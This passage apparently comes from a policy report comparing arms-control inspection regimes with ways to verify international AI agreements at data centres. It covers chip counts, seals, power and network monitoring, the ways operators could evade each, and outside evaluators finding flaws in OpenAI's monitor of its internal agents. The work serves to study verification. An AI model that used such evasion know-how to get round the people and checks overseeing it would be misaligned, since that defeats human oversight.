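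Several meetings followed, but none produced a replacement. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed that talks needed to start soon. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, responded to a report of an informal deal to observe the limits for six months by saying that any extension would have to be formal. American officials met Russian ones in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese ones the next day. The United States wanted a wider agreement that included China, but China had so far rejected the idea. By August, six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) was reporting that Washington had refused a dialogue on keeping the limits.

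Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held their first three-way discussion of nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial critical of all three leaders, reported in December that there were still no negotiations in any format. No successor treaty limits American and Russian strategic forces or provides for inspections of them.

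### Access that expired and access that was refused

Inspection rights under the INF Treaty expired on terms both sides had agreed in 1987. The United States therefore could not request an inspection when it grew suspicious in 2008, and Russia did not breach any inspection obligation when it refused to show the missile in December 2018. Under New START, the United States still had the right to inspect in 2023, but Russia refused to allow inspections.

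Negotiators can address the first failure by choosing a longer inspection period, making it renewable, or letting a specific event, such as the appearance of a new type of missile, reopen the right to inspect. New START's extension showed that these measures would not have helped with the second failure.

A state that is refused an inspection can respond to the breach, even if it never learns what its inspectors would have found. When the right to inspect expires on schedule, there is no breach to respond to, and the loss of information may attract little attention for years.

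The pandemic made this signal less clear under New START. The parties had already halted inspections for a legitimate reason, so there was no obvious date for restarting them. Almost three years passed between the halt and Putin's announcement. An AI agreement that allowed inspections to pause in an emergency would have the same problem unless it also set a date for them to resume.

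## Treaties that extend inspection beyond membership or destruction

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. Its Article 70 sets the default rule for what a state owes after leaving one. The end of a treaty releases the parties "from any obligation further to perform the treaty", in the English text printed by East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987). Ending the treaty does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that the parties created by carrying it out while it was in force. When one state leaves a treaty with many parties, the same rule applies between that state and each of the others from the day its withdrawal takes effect.

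Suppose a state gives six months' notice, turns away an inspection team in the fifth month and leaves in the sixth. It remains responsible for the refusal, and the other parties can still demand a remedy. They probably could not claim the refused visit as a right created before the treaty ended, because admitting the team after withdrawal would be further performance of the treaty.

The rule applies only "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree", so states can arrange for inspections after withdrawal, either through a survival clause in the treaty or through a separate agreement with its own duration. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but states can make these arrangements without ratifying it. Neither the INF Treaty nor START I provided for inspections in a state that had withdrawn.

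### Nuclear safeguards that follow the material

Nuclear safeguards come closest to giving inspectors access after a state leaves a treaty. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections, records, seals and cameras to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Most safeguards agreements follow one of two models, known by the numbers of the IAEA circulars that set them out.

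An INFCIRC/66 agreement covers particular items, such as a reactor that one country has sold to another. The circular's provisions take effect only when a state brings into force an agreement that incorporates them, according to IAEA (2026), and states can also write them into arrangements with each other. The circular recommends that safeguards continue on any plutonium or enriched uranium produced in a covered facility, and on anything the state substitutes for it. If a supplied reactor makes plutonium and the owner moves it to a new plant, the owner must accept inspection there too. The duty normally lasts until the state returns the material, uses it up or dilutes it so far that it is no longer usable.

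An INFCIRC/153 agreement, usually called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires every party without nuclear weapons to have one. It gives inspectors much wider access, but its standard terms keep it in force only while the state is a party to the NPT, which a state can leave on three months' notice. Inspectors therefore lose the wider access when a state leaves the NPT, though the narrower access can continue.

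India, Israel and Pakistan were the three states with INFCIRC/66-type agreements in force in 2023, according to IAEA (2024). None of them has ever joined the NPT, yet all three admit inspectors, so a state can accept inspection without belonging to the treaty that bans the weapons. But they accepted inspectors only at particular facilities, often as a condition of getting foreign technology, and kept them out of the plants that served their weapons programmes. These agreements are therefore weak evidence that a state would let inspectors watch the activity it had left a treaty to pursue.

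### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. Within months, inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. In March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT, then suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

A year later North Korea left the IAEA. According to an IAEA list of safeguards agreements, this did not affect the country's obligations under its own agreement. The duty to accept inspections was in that separate document, which was tied to the NPT rather than to IAEA membership, so North Korea still owed the agency access after leaving it. The drafters of an AI agreement could also separate inspection duties from membership if they expected states to quarrel with the body that employed the inspectors.

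Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. The deal broke down in late 2002. That December North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors, who left on New Year's Eve. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that only one day remained of the notice period it had started in 1993.

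North Korea therefore expelled the inspectors while it was still a party to the treaty, when a survival clause would have added nothing to its duties. The clause would have mattered only after the withdrawal, by making the continued refusal of inspections unlawful beyond dispute.

The other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. In June 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, the UN Security Council demanded in Resolution 1874 that it retract its "announcement of withdrawal" and return to the treaty and to safeguards. The phrase leaves open whether North Korea had left. The legal question has made little practical difference. According to IAEA (2023), the agency applied no safeguards in North Korea in 2022 and could draw no conclusion about the country's nuclear material.

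North Korea also had an older agreement, signed in 1977 and of the INFCIRC/66 type, for a research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union. A comprehensive agreement suspends such older agreements without ending them, so the 1977 agreement arguably revived if the withdrawal was valid. That would have given the IAEA a right to inspect the reactor after North Korea left. This is about the closest any nuclear case has come to testing inspection rights that outlast membership, and the IAEA has not been able to use them.

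Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007, more than four years after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Under a new political bargain, North Korea shut the plants down in return for fuel oil and other benefits. The inspectors stayed for 21 months, until North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. So a state that says it has left a treaty can sometimes be persuaded to admit inspectors temporarily in return for benefits. Their access depended on that bargain rather than on any remaining duty under the NPT.

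### Resolution 1887 and the suppliers

On 24 September 2009, at a summit chaired by Barack Obama, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887. The full text is in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009). The council promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, which matches the default rule in Article 70.

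The more original provisions addressed countries that export nuclear technology. The council encouraged them to reserve a right to take back material and equipment if the buyer left or broke its safeguards agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*, this right would also cover plutonium or enriched uranium that the buyer produced with imported material or technology. The council also urged exporters to make continued safeguards a condition of sale, so that inspections of the supplied items would go on even if the buyer ended its agreement with the IAEA.

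These provisions are a weaker deterrent to withdrawal than the White House suggested, because "encourages" and "urges" oblige nobody. Each supplier has to put the condition into its own contracts. The timing is sensible, however, because a buyer agrees to inspections after exit when it most wants the goods. It may also need fuel and spare parts from the same supplier for decades.

The method covers only what a state imports. North Korea made its plutonium in a reactor it built itself and fuelled with its own uranium, so conditions of sale would not have applied to either. Taking equipment back also requires the cooperation of the state that has it, as inspection does.

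Exporters of AI chips could set a similar condition, which would be most useful against states that cannot make their own. Extending the condition to what the chips produce would be harder. Inspectors can weigh and seal the plutonium from a reactor, but a model trained on imported chips can be copied to hardware that no contract covers.

### Ten years at a converted chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy the plants that made them or convert those plants to permitted work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The owner's choice between destruction and conversion affects inspectors' later access to the plant, under the rules in the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*.

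If the owner destroys everything on the plant's declared inventory, the OPCW confirms this, ends its regular verification of the site and promptly removes its instruments. If the owner converts the plant, ten years of inspections follow. The period begins when the OPCW's director-general certifies that the conversion is complete, so every converted plant gets the same ten years regardless of when it finishes, a guarantee that neither missile treaty provided.

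The convention makes conversion fairly difficult:

- The owner must justify the request, and for a plant not already in permitted use the justification must cover its economic needs. The OPCW inspects the site within 90 days of receiving the request, and the conference of all the parties decides whether to approve it.
- The owner must destroy all specialised equipment and remove the features that distinguish the buildings from ordinary industrial ones.
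- A converted plant may not make, process or consume any chemical on the convention's first two schedules, which list chemical weapons and the substances most closely connected with them. It may handle other highly toxic chemicals only if the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, decides that this poses no risk to the convention.

During the ten years, the owner must give inspectors "unimpeded access to the facility at any time". They can observe every area, activity and piece of equipment, and take samples to check for banned chemicals and their traces. The owner must also report on the plant's activities every year. On the rest of the industrial site, inspectors get managed access only, which lets the host protect unrelated secrets while still answering their questions. Data centres that house several customers in one building would need a similar boundary.

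On paper, these rights are stronger than the OPCW's rights at a closed weapons plant awaiting destruction, where it can make up to four inspections a year and normally gives 48 hours' notice. The difference makes sense because seals on equipment would reveal an attempt to restart an idle plant, whereas a working chemical plant has staff, deliveries and running machinery every day. The same reasoning would support inspecting a data centre more closely if it had moved to permitted work than if it had been switched off.

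When the ten years end, the Executive Council decides on "the nature of continued verification measures", taking account of recommendations from the OPCW's staff. This wording implies that some verification will continue and only its form is undecided, which is an improvement on the INF Treaty's fixed end date. But the rule leaves inspectors' access undefined if the council cannot agree. A safer version would keep the existing rights in place until the council decided.

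By the end of 2018, the owners had destroyed 74 of the 97 declared weapons plants, and five states had converted the other 23, according to a United Nations document. The last of the ten-year periods should therefore end by 2028. The OPCW planned three inspections of former weapons plants in 2024 (OPCW 2024) and carried out two, both at converted plants in Libya. These took 25 of that year's 3,530 inspector days (OPCW 2025). An inspectorate can have strong rights of access at a few converted sites without spending much of its time on them.

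The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, but the OPCW still carried out 200 inspections of ordinary industrial plants in 2024 to address the risk of renewed production. These inspections have no end date, so a converted plant may remain open to routine visits after its ten years are over if it makes chemicals that the industrial rules cover.

The ten-year duty binds a "State Party", so it ends if the state withdraws, which the convention allows on 90 days' notice. The withdrawal article leaves in place a state's duties under other rules of international law, particularly the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. It does not give inspectors a right to return.

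### Different periods for different activities in the Iran deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, a political commitment rather than a treaty, set several monitoring periods of different lengths. The parties began to carry it out in January 2016, and the dates below count from then.

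| What the IAEA monitored | Agreed period | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| The enrichment plant at Natanz, with daily access on request | 15 years | 2031 |
| Rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of centrifuges | 20 years | 2036 |
| Uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment | 25 years | 2041 |
| Wider information and access under the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a safeguards agreement | No end date | None |

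Iran's cap on its stock of enriched uranium was also to last 15 years, so some monitoring would have continued for five or ten years after the cap expired. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the ban outlasted the inspections. A secret enrichment plant needs both uranium and centrifuges, so if inspectors had tracked every rotor and every drum of ore, Iran would also have needed a secret rotor workshop and a secret source of uranium. The negotiators evidently set the longest monitoring periods for the supplies essential to a secret plant.

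The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran had stated in the deal's text that it would treat reimposed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, in whole or in part. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 in response to the American withdrawal, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). IAEA (2023) dates the interruption of its monitoring under the deal to 23 February 2021.

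Periods of 15, 20 and 25 years had thus all stopped after little more than five. Their different lengths did not protect them, because all three depended on the same exchange of limits for sanctions relief. The gap also did lasting damage, and in 2023 the IAEA was still seeking measures to improve its knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate. Inspectors cannot simply resume a count of rotors after a two-year break, because nobody outside Iran knows how many it made in the meantime. Inspectors counting AI chips as they left a factory would have the same difficulty after an interruption.

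Iran remained in the NPT, so its comprehensive safeguards agreement still applied, and inspectors kept visiting its declared nuclear sites until June 2025. Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that month, and the IAEA stopped its verification work in the country when the attacks began (IAEA, 2025). Because war caused the stoppage, no choice of inspection period could have prevented it.

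In November 2025 the IAEA's governing board complained that Iran had failed for five months to provide requested information about its enriched uranium and its safeguarded facilities. The board also noted in its resolution (IAEA 2025) that the agency's tasks under six older Security Council resolutions had applied again since 28 September. Hours after the agency demanded the information, Iran said it was withdrawing from an agreement to resume inspections, Firstpost reported. At the start of 2026 none of the deal's monitoring periods was operating, although the shortest had been due to run for five more years. The ordinary safeguards agreement rested on a separate, older commitment, so it gave inspectors four more years in Iran after the special arrangements collapsed.

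### Investment treaties and the problem of enforcement

Under many investment treaties, states accept duties that last for a fixed period after they leave. The treaties protect foreign companies from unfair treatment by the host government, and survival clauses keep that protection in place for 10 to 20 years after a state's exit. The Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investments, sets 20 years for investments made before the exit. Italy's withdrawal from it took effect in 2016, but the British oil company Rockhopper still brought a claim the next year, and in 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay it compensation. A review committee annulled the award in 2025.

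These clauses show that governments will accept long obligations that survive withdrawal, but the obligations are much easier to enforce than a right of inspection because the departing state does not have to give anyone access to its sites. An investor can start a case without help from its own government, and the tribunal can sit in another country and decide even if the departing state refuses to take part. If the investor wins and the state does not pay, courts in many countries can order the seizure of the state's commercial property on their territory.

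Inspectors need to enter a site promptly. A tribunal could rule that a state had unlawfully refused a visit, and could perhaps award damages, but it could not get the inspectors into the building. The ruling might also take years, by which time the state could have moved whatever they wanted to see. Damages can make up for an investor's loss long after the event, but they would not show the other parties how many chips were running at a data centre on the day they asked to inspect it.

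## What inspectors could establish at a declared data centre

Inspectors at a declared data centre would want to know whether the declared chips are there, whether any have left, whether they are running and whether their work is permitted. The answers they need depend on what the state has promised. They need to know what the chips compute under a limit on training, but not at a site that has shut down, where running any chip is a violation. After a state withdraws, no rule separates permitted work from banned work, so inspectors who still had access could report only how many chips the site held and how heavily it used them.

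### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit each site, count its chips and install security cameras that would show if any were removed. Inspectors working from a list could start immediately if states were willing to let them in. The first visit would resemble an INF baseline inspection.

Serial numbers would make the count more useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor and control AI hardware, describes a registry that follows each chip from the factory to its destruction. START I's missile identifiers worked in a similar way. If inspectors found a chip's number at two sites, or at none, the declaration would be wrong.

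Inspectors could check a random sample of positions instead of reading every number. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and has secretly removed 1,000 of them. Checking 300 randomly chosen positions would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If the site had removed only 100 chips, the same sample would give them about a 26 per cent chance, and they would need to check some 3,000 positions to reach 95 per cent.

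A number printed on a case doesn't prove that a working chip is inside, so a host could put dummies in place of missing chips. A secret key built into the chip is harder to fake. Inspectors send the chip a random message, and it returns a digital signature that only its key could have produced. Scher and Thiergart identify key theft as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted the key could make another computer answer in the chip's place.

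### Chips that leave

Portal monitoring worked because missiles are large. Soviet inspectors at Magna could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile stage. But an AI chip fits in a rucksack, so guards at a data centre's gate would have to check staff, toolboxes and broken equipment going out for repair.

Even when the chips leave with their supporting equipment, a lorry that could have carried one missile could carry a small data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a working facility with the computing power of 100 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, fits inside a 12-metre container.

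Seals and cameras inside the building look more practical than searches at the gate. A seal on a server cabinet would show if the cabinet had been opened, and a camera could show who opened it. Both are already standard in the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. They would suit a closed data centre best, since nobody there has much reason to open a cabinet. At a working site, chips fail and technicians replace them, so inspectors would have to match each broken seal to a repair record and account for the old chip.

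Chips could also help show where they are. In the method Ansari describes, trusted servers send a chip a coded message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The method could reveal that a chip had gone abroad, but probably not that it had moved to a warehouse across town. It can't locate a chip that is switched off.

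### Switched off or running

A complete shutdown is the easiest condition to check. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that operators can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires the operator to switch the chips off if the treaty's technical body decides that inspectors cannot tell what they are doing. Inspectors or approved devices must then continuously confirm that the chips stay off.

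Power and cooling measurements are useful here because the expected reading is close to zero. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need large chillers or cooling towers. A hundred of them draw about 100 kilowatts, which would stand out on the meter if the hall were otherwise shut down but would add only about 1 per cent to the load if the other 9,900 were running. Inspectors would also have to find every cable and generator that supplies the building.

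A shutdown is much easier to reverse than the destruction of a missile, because the operator only has to restore the power. Occasional visits like those to former SS-20 bases would therefore be a weak check unless seals and meters monitored the data centre between visits.

Inspectors can learn much less from power readings at a site that is allowed to run. As Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a chip's energy use equals the number of operations it performs multiplied by the energy per operation, plus a background load. A meter measures only the total. The energy per operation varies widely with how the operator runs the work, so very different amounts of computing can produce the same reading.

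The researchers took their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to all the work the chip could have done openly. This is an upper limit, and a cheating schedule they worked out hid less, though still a large share. The limit fell to a few per cent in the strictest case they considered, where the verifier could re-run the declared work under known operating conditions. The figures assume a perfect meter and come from single chips, so they may not apply to a whole data centre.

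The INF Treaty's neutron detectors could distinguish the SS-20 from the SS-25 by a wide margin because the two missiles carried different numbers of warheads. No comparable difference naturally separates permitted computing from banned computing.

### What the chips are computing

Software can classify computing jobs by their use of power, memory and network connections. Ansari reports that such classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in those tests were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who are. A 5 per cent error rate would also produce many false alarms at a site that runs thousands of jobs a day.

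An agreement could instead require chips to be arranged in a way that makes banned work difficult. Training across many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The INF Treaty had a comparable rule that lookalike stages must not be interchangeable. The limit on connections may become less effective over time, because developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari.

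#### A gate for data

Network monitoring comes closest to portal monitoring, but it checks data leaving a building where the Votkinsk inspectors checked railcars. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device for it. It depends on hashes, which are short codes computed from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes its hash, but the hash doesn't reveal what the data says. The device would work as follows:

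1. It sits on every connection between the data centre's computers and the outside world.
2. It rewrites the technical labels on each packet of data and adjusts the packet's timing, so that the operator can't use them to send hidden messages.
3. It computes a hash of the packet's contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive.
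4. The operator stores the original data. Inspectors can later pick any hash, and the operator must produce the matching data for a secure facility to check.

Random checks would also be very useful here. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data had passed through.

The device would not stop a banned training run, but it would make it hard to get the results out through the monitored connections. Inspectors would still need to make sure that the building had no hidden cable or transmitter and that nobody walked out with a disk. Users' messages could also conceal information, a problem the design leaves unsolved. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months, which seems little work for something that could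 become the main check on a working site.

#### Re-running samples

The operator keeps records of the work its chips did, and inspectors can test those records by repeating part of the work. During a training run, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and notes which data it used between snapshots. Inspectors choose two consecutive snapshots, repeat the recorded steps from the earlier one and check whether they arrive at the later one.

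*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that applies this idea to models a company adapts or runs for a customer. It divides the model into blocks of layers, records the values that pass between the blocks and gives the customer hashes of those records. A checker uses the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the records. The system then repeats the computation in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change.

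Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because AI chips can produce slightly different results from the same inputs. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, and an operator might hide something within them.

A successful re-run shows that the declared work took place, but the chips may also have done other work. Scher and Thiergart describe a check for this called "compute accounting", which compares the verified work with everything the site could have done. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify records for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 chip-hours remain unverified, equal to 500 chips running all month. The agreement's limit determines whether that is enough for a violation. The calculation requires knowing how efficiently the chips ran, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,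 2025) lists as an open research problem.

If the agreement caps the amount of computation in a training run, inspectors could tell from a verified record whether the run was permitted. To enforce a ban on dangerous capabilities, they would also have to test the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether test results mean much outside the conditions of the test. For now, a limit on chips or computation would be much easier to verify than a limit on what models can do.

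### Which methods are ready

Ansari rates each method on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The table below gives those ratings, except for the network device, which exists only as a design.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | Nearest missile counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | How many chips are present that day | Now | Baseline and short-notice inspections |
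| Serial-number registry | Whether a chip is where the host declared it | Near-term | START I's missile identifiers |
| Timed replies from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term for software versions | None |
| Power measurements | Whether a large site is running | Now for rough detection; near-term for recognising AI work | Neutron readings |
| Workload classification | What kind of job is running | Now with honest operators; near-term with dishonest ones | X-rays at Votkinsk |
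| Hashes of network traffic | What data entered and left | Design only | Portal monitoring |
| Re-running training samples | Whether the declared work took place | Needs research | Opening a canister chosen at random |
| Counters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research | None |

With the methods available now, inspectors could mostly check buildings and hardware. Methods for determining what the chips compute are still in development. Chip counters would take especially long. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years for enough of the new chips to enter service.

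Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around technical verification methods until research makes substantial progress, and suggest relying on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence until then.

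Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites. They expect existing proposals to be enough because inspectors can always resort to a shutdown. Their argument works technically, but it assumes that inspectors control the site. A host that earns money from its chips, or uses them for defence, would probably resist switching them off whenever inspectors were unsure.

Scher and Thiergart note that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. An inspectorate that started work now would therefore need people on site more often than one that started in five years, and would have to concentrate on counts, seals and shutdowns.

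### Copies, rented computing and undeclared sites

Inspectors could find every declared chip in its slot and still not know whether the state had copied a banned model's weights to a disk years earlier. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep weights inside a data centre, which inspectors would monitor closely. This could help contain models trained after monitoring began, but it would not recover older copies.

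A state whose own chips are switched off could also rent computing abroad, whereas nobody could have used the Votkinsk assembly line from another country. Cloud companies could report large customers, and Ansari considers identity checks feasible in the near term. But a customer could divide the work among several companies. In one theoretical example, the training run for a model called BLOOM is split into 58 smaller runs, each of which might fall below a reporting threshold. The companies would have to share records to detect this. An agreement would therefore need rules for rented computing as well as for buildings.

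Undeclared sites would be a weak point, as they were in the INF Treaty. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tries to hide it, but smaller ones soon become hard to tell from ordinary commercial buildings. A deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go undetected. Better inspection of declared sites would not reduce this risk and might give a cheater more reason to build an undeclared one.

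### What the Uppsala comparison found

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. It resulted from two days in April 2026 when about 60 arms control specialists, researchers and students worked with treaty data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

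Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Inspectors came from an institution, such as the IAEA, in only 4.9 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent under treaties with many parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate. Two states can arrange mutual visits, but this becomes unwieldy with dozens of states, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

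The contrast is large but rests on fairly few cases. The percentages fit a split of 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral mechanisms, which would mean that only three bilateral mechanisms used an institution. Even among the multilateral mechanisms, slightly more than half did not use one. The data therefore show that large treaties often use an inspectorate, but not that they need one. For an agreement between only the United States and China, most of the precedents would point towards mutual inspection.

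Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with site visits as a backup. They also suggest that unusual readings should automatically trigger a special inspection, because states have often been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

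The argument for remote monitoring is reasonable, but the figure alone doesn't show that it worked better. The IAEA watches nuclear material that may sit in one place for years, which suits cameras and seals. At a data centre, the equipment that could monitor computing continuously still needs the most development. For the next few years, inspectors would probably have to rely mainly on visits rather than remote monitoring.

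In the dataset, all ten clauses that protected satellites and other national technical means from interference, and all seven that banned concealment, were in bilateral treaties. The post recommends that an AI treaty with many members also protect national technical means, though apparently no treaty with many members in the dataset does so.

The post names three limits to the comparison. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can check whether a banned substance is present. AI companies would compete to hire the inspectors. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 have needed little revision. The post does not address whether states would agree to such a treaty.

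### Protecting secrets

Someone with access to a data centre's files could take the most valuable thing in it, whereas an inspector at Votkinsk could learn something about the SS-25 but could not take the missile. Baker and colleagues therefore want declarations about the use of chips to remain encrypted, with a computer checking them and people seeing only the result.

One way to do this is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some processors. The host supplies its encrypted model and records, and the inspectors supply their encrypted tests. Both sides examine the program that will combine these inputs. The processor runs only that program and signs the result, which may be a single "pass" or "fail". The host can see that such a short answer reveals little secret information, and the inspectors can see that the host did not alter the test.

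The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has used the technology to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues warn that a capable state could probably break into current versions. Ansari reports that they did not yet work across many chips at once, which a check on a large training run would require.

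Harack and colleagues propose a separate data centre that both sides help to verify. The host would send encrypted records to this centre, which would re-run selected work without showing inspectors the records or the model. Both sides would have to trust the centre's building, chips and software. That would be hard to achieve, but it might be easier than securing every data centre in the agreement.

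Protecting the host's secrets can conflict with good testing. If the host can read the inspectors' tests in advance, it can be sure that they won't extract secrets, but it can also prepare a model to pass them. If the host can't read them, the program has to restrict what the tests may contain. A similar conflict caused the disputes over re-entry vehicle covers under START I.

Military computing would be harder to inspect because even its purpose and timing may be secret. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A state could put its military chips in a separate building and let inspectors count and seal them, while restricting what they learn about the work. This would protect secrets, but the building would be an obvious place for a banned training run unless the agreement limited the number of chips there.

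### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to try some of the access rules that a treaty would need. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. These evaluators examine models and safety practices, so their work offers more evidence about access and secrecy than about counting chips.

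Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. These ties are a poor basis for independence, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

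The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, goes further. In October six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Inspectors would need the model's architecture to re-run a training sample, so METR's terms would not be enough unless a protected computer did the re-run.

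OpenAI had already tested a more restrictive arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors its internal AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the summary released to the public. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

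On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

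Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A treaty could adapt this rule for secrets a host will not show, so that inspectors would at least report which questions they could not answer.

The companies chose these evaluators and negotiated what they could see, whereas under the INF Treaty the inspecting country chose both the inspectors and the sites. A data-centre inspectorate would need similar independence to check a state that did not want to be inspected.

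## Drafting a fixed inspection period for declared data centres

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wrote the 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would stop states from developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people at every cognitive task, until they could do so safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

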